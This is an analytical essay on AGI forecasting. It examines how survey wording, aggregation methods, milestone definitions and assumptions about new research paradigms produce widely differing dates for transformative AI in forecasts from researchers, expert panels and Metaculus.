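To get a single forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each future year. They report the year in which this average reaches 50%, so 2116 is not the median respondent's answer. If three researchers give probabilities of 90%, 10% and 10% for some year, the average is about 37%, while the median is 10%.

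This matters most for FAOL, because opinion about it is so divided. Adamczewski finds that for 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves are close to 0% and many others are close to 100%, so an average near the middle describes almost no one's view. The sceptics also keep the average from reaching 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski prefers to pool the task and occupation answers and take the median at each year, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement but has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. Pooling makes sense if the two questions describe the same event in different words. If respondents had two events in mind, the pooled date doesn't forecast either of them, just as the average of Ruth's and Imran's answers doesn't.

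He pools the two sets of results partly because he found that the task results had received far more coverage than the occupation results. Many readers therefore know that AI researchers gave 2047 for tasks but not that they also gave 2116 for occupations.

### Anchors

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger wording effect when they asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The median was 5% among graduates who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

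This looks like anchoring, where people start from whatever number is in front of them and adjust too little. A percentage scale suggests whole numbers such as 1 or 5, and a list of freak accidents suggests odds in the millions.

Grace and colleagues cite this result as a warning about their own survey. They think AI researchers may be less susceptible because of their expertise and training in mathematics. They also note that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher figures for extremely bad outcomes. Timeline forecasts are probably less vulnerable than risk estimates, since most of their probabilities are far above one in a million. But the periods and percentages a survey offers can act as anchors, as the two answer formats suggest.

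### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with its expert panel, LEAP. In its first survey, in 2025, it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

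A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer the institute's question with 23%, the average share they expect, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance.

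The critic also pointed out that some forecasters would not know what to enter. For example, someone who saw a 51% chance that everyone would vote for "rapid" and a 49% chance that no one would might enter either 51%, the average, or 100%, the most likely result.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point after the blogger titotal also made it, and corrected both its report and its announcement. In the corrected wording, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert expects 28% of panelists to choose the slow scenario. The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree.

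The critic also objected that the slowest option already assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no separate option, and the label "slow" may have encouraged them to see such progress as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario. That defence is reasonable, but it means the 28% combines people who expected the slow scenario with people who expected almost no progress.

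### What the medians can be used for

The survey can't show how long after HLMI to expect FAOL. No respondent estimated that interval, and if tasks make up occupations, FAOL can't come after HLMI. For the same reason, a difference between two published forecasts for different definitions may have little to do with the definitions. If one group says 2047 for "all tasks" and another says 2080 for "all jobs", the second group may be no more sceptical about AI than the first.

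The survey is much better at showing how opinion changes, because Grace and colleagues repeat the questions in almost the same words, so any bias from the wording is likely to be similar each time. Both even-odds dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Respondents from the two original conferences answered much like the full sample, so the wider pool of participants doesn't explain the shift. The survey also shows how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

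The medians have a mixed record at best as predictions. In 2023 the researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics by about 2050. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved one by July 2026. LEAP's experts have made similar mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, their median forecast was that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed, though scores on later sets may be lower.

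*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd finds that AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated progress. This is a reason to suspect that 2047 is too late for HLMI. It is weaker evidence about FAOL, since success at mathematics and programming reveals little about how long the last few occupations will take to automate.

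In its FAQ, AI Impacts recommends treating the survey's forecasts as "rough estimates". Adamczewski advises against reducing them to a single year and suggests quoting at least two points on the curve. A fair short summary would also include the survey's date and the question's wording. For example, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, but gave much lower chances when asked about every occupation.

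## How far apart the milestones lie in current forecasts

The survey of AI researchers is now three years old. Forecasts from 2026 give dates from 2027 to the late 2050s, but they cover at least seven different events, and the forecasters disagree about AI as well as about definitions. Some forecasters have dated more than one event, which helps to separate these two causes of the spread. When the same panel dates two milestones, the gap can't be due to a difference of opinion between panels.

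### Two milestones from one panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using its definition with a 90th-percentile standard and a cost limit. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Each group therefore gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by its own median date and reaches 50% only some years later.

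In the same weeks, the panel forecast a much narrower milestone. METR measures the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours they would take a human expert. The median expert gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts therefore expect AGI about 25 years after a model can reliably do a day's programming.

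The panel may be too cautious about the near future. Its experts expected the longest such task at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

Some experts on the panel seem to expect AI to matter as much as agriculture before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI. The panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach the top two levels, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. They put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average and the second combines medians.

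### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones instead of a single AGI:

- *Automated coder*: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- *Superhuman AI researcher*: the company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI*: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
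- *Superintelligence*: an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The automated coder milestone comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and superintelligence comes from its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Superintelligence entails top-expert-dominating AI, which in turn entails the earlier milestones, provided that "virtually all" tasks include AI research and that AI research includes writing the code.

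In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, and he reduced the task length to one year. He estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), so on a steady trend this revision alone would bring his date forward by about six months.

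In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's estimates give a simple forecast:

1. AI currently doubles the engineers' speed, so uplift is 2 and uplift minus 1 is 1.
2. Uplift minus 1 doubles every five months.
3. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 has to reach 19.
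4. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings, which is 21 months.

One forecast puts the arrival of an automated coder around May 2028. Its estimate of how much AI currently helps rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overstate the benefit. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the project's full model was too confident. He reduced its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its probability of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

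The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The project admits that it had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Part of the difference between earlier and later forecasts could therefore come from this change in assumptions.

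By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They inferred from METR's report that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance. Their methods still give dates more than a year apart for the same milestone. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027, while extrapolating employees' reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. If AI research includes coding, an automated coder should also arrive in 2027, earlier than both of the April medians.

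Tadepalli doubts that AI is helping this much. His earlier estimate assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. He has since worked out that, if this were true, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to use frontier AI instead of an older model. By his calculation, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. He also suspects that wording affects people's answers. He bets that people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive wouldn't say it makes them 1,100% more productive, although the two are equivalent.

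Forecasts of "superintelligence in 2027" can also refer to different events, because writers use the word for different milestones. In the AI Futures Project's list, superintelligence is the last milestone. Tadepalli uses the word for top-expert-dominating AI, one step before the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies it even to an AI that can only automate AI research, two steps before the last. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

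### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus's medians for a "weakly general" AI and a general one, September 2027 and November 2030, are just over three years apart. Each question requires a single system that passes a set of tests:

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
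| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad academic exam |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from the instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |

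Despite the names, the tests don't guarantee that a general AI is also a weakly general one. Nothing in the right-hand column requires a machine to learn an Atari game quickly, so a system could in principle build the car and fail at Montezuma's Revenge. The order of the two medians is therefore a prediction, though a very plausible one. Metaculus's general AI also doesn't have to do any job. It needs a robotic skill that LEAP's AGI doesn't, but it could pass every test and still be unable to do an accountant's job.

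### The forecasts side by side

Lee compares the forecasts of the State of AI Report, the AI Futures Project and LEAP in a table that includes a row for the event each one predicts. Without that row, a reader might assume all three dates are for AGI. The table below adds the other forecasts and the condition attached to each.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benaich, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | None stated |
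| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 | None |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | General AI | Median November 2030 | None |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Unclear |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Fastest feasible progress |
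| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial slowdown |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | Median 2030 | None |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 | None, after multiplying by 80% |
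| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | About 40% by 2047 | None, after multiplying by 80% |

Definitions can't explain the widest gap in this table, because the milestone with the earlier forecast is the harder one in most respects. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of an AI as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, while LEAP's experts give their AGI milestone about a 20% chance by 2039. An AI that met the first definition would easily beat the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all of their tasks, though it might still fall short of LEAP's definition if it cost too much to run or its maker kept it private. The stricter wording in the footnote to LEAP's article would make the two milestones nearly the same, which would still leave the gap unexplained.

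The difference in conditions explains little of the gap. Suppose LEAP's experts thought that a deliberate slowdown was 50% likely and that it would rule out AGI before 2040. They would then put the chance of AGI by 2039 without a slowdown at 40%, still far below what Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies for that year. The panel also answered six months before METR published its report on Anthropic, and some panel members may have changed their minds since. Even so, most of the gap must come from disagreement about AI itself.

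### What each added condition costs

A definition can change a forecast far more when it adds conditions that are hard to meet. Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on the probability of AGI by 2043, defining AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, though they considered AGI likely eventually and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

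Their method was to list ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the ones before it had happened:

| Condition | Chance, given those above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
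| Cheap, good robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Much of the fall in probability comes from the definition. AGI could exist without meeting the conditions on cost, robots and mass production, but it could not do most human work cheaply. Multiplying the probabilities of the other seven conditions gives about 9%, or 23 times the estimate with all ten. This is only approximate, since the later estimates assume that the earlier conditions hold. Still, the same two people, with the same beliefs, could put the probability of AGI by 2043 at either a fraction of 1% or nearly 10%, depending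 on how they define AGI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also read the contest's question strictly, as requiring systems already deployed at scale by 2043. The contest's wording covers only what people could train an AI to do, so a judge who said 20% may have been thinking of the capability alone. Some of the gap between the judges' estimates and the essay's could therefore come from confusing feasibility with adoption.

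The usual objection to a long chain like this is that it can make almost anything look unlikely, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, had about a 2% chance of doing so. Silver had given him even odds at each of six hurdles. Someone who has cleared five hurdles is usually a much stronger candidate than anyone thought at the start, so the chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

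Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said they had estimated each one on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. In a world with AGI, for instance, they expected companies to build chip factories much faster than today, but also expected more regulation and a higher risk of war. This is the right method, but small errors in the estimates compound. Ten steps at 70% each give a combined probability of 2.8%, while ten at 90% give 35%. Someone who thinks each estimate should have been moderately higher could therefore reach the judges' range without rejecting any of the steps.

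Their cost estimate now looks the most doubtful. They based it on the computing power of the human brain, which they thought would be enormously expensive to match with chips. In the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, or about $13 for each hour the median project took a person. It failed at most of the projects, so the budget doesn't show what an AGI would cost. But it is some evidence that useful intellectual work needs much less computing than they assumed.

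### The same definition, decades apart

Forecasters can disagree widely even when they use the same definition. In 2023, three experienced AI forecasters estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, said 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40.

The question is hard to misunderstand. "Current" fixes the list of jobs, "able to" makes feasibility the test, and "fully remote" excludes plumbing and nursing. The last 1% or so is in some doubt, because employers might reserve a few jobs for people who can take legal responsibility, but that can hardly explain the 36-year gap. Kokotajlo and Erdil expected AI to progress at very different speeds. By 2025 Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work had moved to about 2045. That event is, if anything, slightly harder than the one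 in the 2023 question, so the earlier date reflects a change of mind rather than an easier target.

The three also agreed more than their medians suggest, because each gave a wide range of dates with a long tail of late ones, and the ranges overlapped considerably. Kokotajlo's forecasts have kept that shape. In early 2026 his most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. That meant a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later.

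Sceptics and enthusiasts can cite different parts of a curve like this and appear to disagree. Kokotajlo's view at the time fit both "it could come within two years" and "it may well take more than ten". His uncertainty about when one milestone would arrive was far larger than the gaps he expected between milestones.

### Whether the milestones will arrive together

Some people think that definitions hardly matter because AI will meet all of them at about the same time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, says this once seemed possible because AI might have advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, meeting the various definitions of AGI within a short period. Mowshowitz expects top-expert-dominating AI or superintelligence to come soon after a superhuman AI researcher, because that researcher could build better AIs.

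The arithmetic of exponential growth supports the idea when growth is fast. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the time between two thresholds is:

gap = doubling time × log₂(higher threshold ÷ lower threshold)

In the AI Futures Project's uplift method, Kokotajlo placed the automated coder at an uplift of 20, but the project's full model has a median of 32. At the higher threshold, uplift minus 1 has to reach 31 instead of 19, which takes about 0.7 more doublings. That delays the milestone by three and a half months if the doubling time is five months, but would delay it by three and a half years if the doubling time were five years, so the choice of definition matters more in forecasts of slow progress.

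The argument also relies on the speed-up applying to everything the later milestone requires. Suppose that going from automated AI research to an AI that can do every desk job would take ten years at today's pace. If automated researchers made all of that work ten times as fast, it would take one year. But suppose four of those years are spent waiting for results that researchers can't hurry, such as whether a manager's decisions paid off or a patient recovered. The other six years would shrink to about seven months, but the total would still be more than four and a half years, and no speed-up in the research could bring it below four.

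Tadepalli thinks this step is the main point of dispute between people with short and long timelines. He finds it generally plausible that tasks with no clear measure of success would hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters don't agree on the gaps either. The speed of the later stages in their model depends mostly on how quickly AI improves at "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project reports that the model takes one year to get from an automated coder to superintelligence on Kokotajlo's settings, and 1.75 years if his figure for research taste is replaced with Lifland's. For his part of the August forecast, Halstead capped the wait between an automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in some simulations and set no cap in others.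 He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum wait of six months, in case of obstacles the model had left out.

Lifland's expected gap has changed. In April 2025, Lifland expected top-expert-dominating AI one year after a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder. By January 2026, Lifland's medians were early 2032 for an automated coder and the start of 2035 for top-expert-dominating AI, about three years apart. A commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the LessWrong copy of the April 2026 update, expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did but top-expert-dominating AI later. A single date for "AGI" would hide the commenter's expectation of a longer gap.

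Toner disagrees that the milestones will arrive together, because progress hasn't been smooth. AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others, so long gaps between meeting one definition and meeting the next are likely. GPT-6 Astra supports this view, since it surpassed human efficiency at learning unfamiliar games without having shown the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

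Toner compares AGI to a cloud. From a distance, people can point at it and understand one another. In the early 2000s, it was enough for "general" AI to mean something unlike a spam filter. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so using the word no longer makes clear what someone means. On this view, the vagueness matters more as AI gets closer to AGI, whereas it would matter less if the milestones converged.

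While AI is strong at coding and weak elsewhere, it may meet some definitions of AGI several years before others. It may then meet the rest in quick succession if automated research works as well outside AI as Mowshowitz expects. The choice of definition would therefore probably matter more for a forecast about 2028 than for one about 2060.

Toner proposes dropping the term AGI and naming the event that is supposed to change things. If the worry is an intelligence explosion, that event is the full automation of AI research. If it is permanent mass unemployment, the event is AI as adaptable as people. If it is human extinction caused by AI, the event is AI that no longer needs people to supply its chips and energy. These events could happen years apart, and a single AGI forecast is not much help in preparing for any of them.

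Specific milestones also have faults. In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Steve Newman tried to find some that were clear, hard to meet by a trick and closely tied to AI's effects on the world. One candidate was the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI could resolve. But once AI can handle a request, somebody will use it to do so. Only the requests that AI can't handle will remain open, so the measured share would stay near zero however good AI became. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting" and found that most tests based on paid work have this problem. Only two of his candidates seemed to meet all his conditions: getting top marks in the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, and walking into a stranger's house and doing the laundry.

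## Whether expecting AGI means expecting a new paradigm in AI research

Some people who doubt that language models can lead to AGI still expect AGI within a decade or two. They are therefore also predicting, perhaps without realizing it, that someone will find a different way of building AI by then. How different it would have to be depends heavily on how they define AGI.

### The lower bound

Fix a definition of AGI and a date. If AGI exists by then, either current methods were enough to produce it or somebody found a new AI paradigm in time. Every future with AGI falls under at least one of these headings, so:

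P(AGI) ≤ P(current methods reach AGI) + P(new paradigm)

The right-hand side can be larger than P(AGI), because researchers might find a new paradigm when current methods would have been enough anyway, or find one that never leads to AGI. Rearranging gives a minimum:

P(new paradigm) ≥ P(AGI) − P(current methods reach AGI)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and gives a 20% chance that current methods will be enough to reach it by then. The remaining 40% is the chance that AGI arrives by then but requires a new paradigm, so the forecaster's probability of a new paradigm by the end of 2035 must be at least 40%. It may be higher, because researchers might also find a new paradigm if AGI doesn't arrive by then or if current methods are enough.

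That minimum assumes that a new paradigm always leads to AGI by the deadline. Someone might instead find one in 2034, too late to develop it, or find one that turns out not to be enough. Suppose that in futures where current methods fall short, a new paradigm has only an even chance of producing AGI by the end of 2035. To get 40 futures in which it succeeds, the forecaster needs 80 in which someone finds it. In general:

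P(new paradigm) ≥ (P(AGI) − P(current methods reach AGI)) ÷ P(a new paradigm leads to AGI in time)

With these numbers, the probability of a new paradigm has to be 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 80%. Current methods fall short in exactly 80 of the 100 futures, so the forecaster has to expect a new paradigm in every one of them. That is a very strong prediction from someone who may only have meant that AGI was somewhat more likely than not. If a new paradigm had less than an even chance of leading to AGI in time, the forecaster's numbers couldn't all be right. At 25%, for example, the probability of AGI could be at most 20% + 25% × 80%, or 40%.

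### An easier definition and a smaller minimum

Suppose the forecaster is a translator, and the 60% was for an AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. The translator gives an 80% chance that an AI "can do my job" by the end of 2035, and a 75% chance that current methods will produce one by then. The minimum probability of a new paradigm therefore falls to 5% (80% − 75%).

| What the translator means by AGI | AGI by 2035 | Current methods reach it | Minimum for a new paradigm | Minimum if half of new paradigms lead to AGI in time |
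|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | 60% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Can do the translator's job | 80% | 75% | 5% | 10% |

The definition with the higher probability of AGI has the smaller minimum probability of a new paradigm, because the minimum depends on the gap between the two starting figures. If the translator accepts all four starting figures, the larger minimum applies, since the chance that someone finds a new paradigm by 2035 doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. But someone who has only forecast when AI will do their job has committed to very little about AI research.

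The two starting figures have to refer to the same definition. Combining 80% for the translator's job with 20% for human-like learning would give a minimum of 60%, but the translator's beliefs don't support that figure. It is easy to make this mistake when combining published opinions, because people who say "Language models will never be AGI" usually have a demanding definition in mind, while high probabilities for the next few years often refer to easier ones.

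A low probability of AGI also implies little about whether forecasters expect a new paradigm. LEAP's experts give AGI, as LEAP defines it, roughly a 20% chance by 2039. An expert who thought current methods had no chance could reach that figure by giving a new paradigm a 20% probability by then, assuming it would certainly lead to AGI in time. If only half of new paradigms did, the expert would need a 40% probability.

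### Whether current methods are enough

According to Sarma and colleagues, the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is whether scaling up current methods will be enough. People who think it will rely on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add data and computing power. These have held over several orders of magnitude, and there is no principled reason to expect them to fail at any particular size. People who disagree point to shortages and to abilities that models lack. By one estimate, sometime between 2026 and 2032 language models will have used up the high-quality public text written by people, and nobody knows whether AI-generated text can fully replace it.

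Critics of scaling often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran for the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report on the state of the field (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a judgment about language models, though the question covered all current approaches. Bouchard also cites the 76% figure.

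The 76% is a share of people, so it can't be used as the probability that current methods will fail. Suppose the 76% each gave scaling a 20% chance of success and everyone else gave it 60%. The average would be about 30%. If the 76% each gave it 2% instead, the average would be about 16%. Both 20% and 2% could be called "unlikely", so the chance of success a forecaster should take from the survey could differ by a factor of about two. The minimum probability of a new paradigm would change with it.

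The question was also about scaling alone. Someone who expects AGI to come from a language model with a much better memory could answer that scaling is unlikely to be enough without expecting a new paradigm. Respondents didn't have to give a date either, so someone who doubted scaling could still have expected AGI soon by another method.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Academics have less access to unreleased models than company researchers do, but they also have a smaller financial stake in the answer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, told Live Science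 that AI companies had invested too much to admit a mistake.

The survey is old for this field. The panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were new. Russell described the gains from scaling since GPT-4 as "incremental and expensive". According to Live Science, some respondents saw the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of trouble. OpenAI released it in August 2025.

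Russell's deeper objection, which doesn't depend on the release schedule, is that current systems are large "feedforward circuits", in which information passes from input to output without looping back. Such a circuit has to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so it needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. As evidence, he says that ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. Reasoning models partly get around this lack of looping by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, which lets information go through the circuit many times. It will take experiments to find out whether that is enough to close the gaps.

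Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes, and complete long, multi-step projects. If models remained brittle on these tasks despite a huge increase in computing power, that would support the people who expect a new paradigm.

In March 2026, the evidence on how well AI could solve unfamiliar problems still looked mixed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI puzzles, found that the best models nearly matched human scores on the first set, though with 20 to 40 times the effort, and did far worse on the second and third. It concluded that neither scaling nor new mechanisms would be enough alone. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's adapter, surpassed human efficiency on the third set. By then,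 AI had also solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen about sixfold.

These results are strong evidence against the view that progress had stalled by early 2025. They don't prove that scaling is enough, because a test score doesn't show whether a model improved through more computing power or new training methods. They also don't show that models have the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI. A forecaster can reasonably give current methods a high chance of meeting definitions that can be satisfied by solving self-contained problems, and a much lower chance of meeting definitions that require an AI to keep learning for months.

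### What counts as a new paradigm

A forecaster also has to decide how big a change must be to count as a new paradigm. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort advances in AI into three grades by size and ask which grade would be needed to fix each of GPT-5's weaknesses. Adam Khoja is also one of the researchers behind the AGI score out of 100.

| Grade | Example | Weaknesses of GPT-5 it could fix, in their view |
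|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Steady research and engineering | Vision, hearing, speed, working memory, invented facts |
| Standard breakthrough | The first reasoning models, in 2024 | Inability to keep learning after training |
| Paradigm shift | The pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models | Probably none |

Their evidence for the top row is mostly the speed of recent progress. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. At that rate, the score would have reached the human average about ten months later. On a test of remembering one's way around a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. For invented facts, their evidence is that Anthropic's models already produced far fewer than OpenAI's, which suggests that known methods can reduce the problem.

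The case is weaker for intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance when asked whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott say that significant improvement through ordinary engineering wouldn't surprise them, because general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. But they don't show a trend for intuitive physics. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that understanding the physical world will take more fundamental advances.

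Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, is the weakness Khoja and Hiscott are least sure about. Current models stop learning when their training ends. Khoja and Hiscott think fixing this will take a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models, and probably nothing bigger, partly because the industry already has ideas to try. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested training a model specifically to learn from the text it is given, or even updating its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) as it works.

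Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's cross-posted article, Khoja says newer models have strengthened this view. A score of 95% requires at least half marks for memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. So if Khoja is right about the size of the problem, meeting the forecast would almost certainly involve a breakthrough in continual learning.

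Whether Khoja is predicting a new paradigm depends on how big a change counts as one. If only a change as big as the transformer counts, current methods account for nearly all of Khoja's 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and the minimum implied chance of a new paradigm by then is close to zero. If a standard breakthrough counts, current methods have almost no chance of reaching AGI, and the minimum is close to 50% for 2028 and 80% for 2030. The AGI forecast is the same in both cases. A new paradigm in the full sense, a change as big as the one that produced language models, corresponds to Khoja's top grade.

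Some proposals are hard to place even with a scale. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) accepts that scaling works but argues that its returns diminish, and recommends building systems of AI agents instead of relying on a single huge model. A forecaster who takes "current methods" to mean ever-larger single models would call this a new paradigm. But developers can build such systems from existing models, so on Khoja's scale the proposal would more naturally count as engineering or at most a standard breakthrough.

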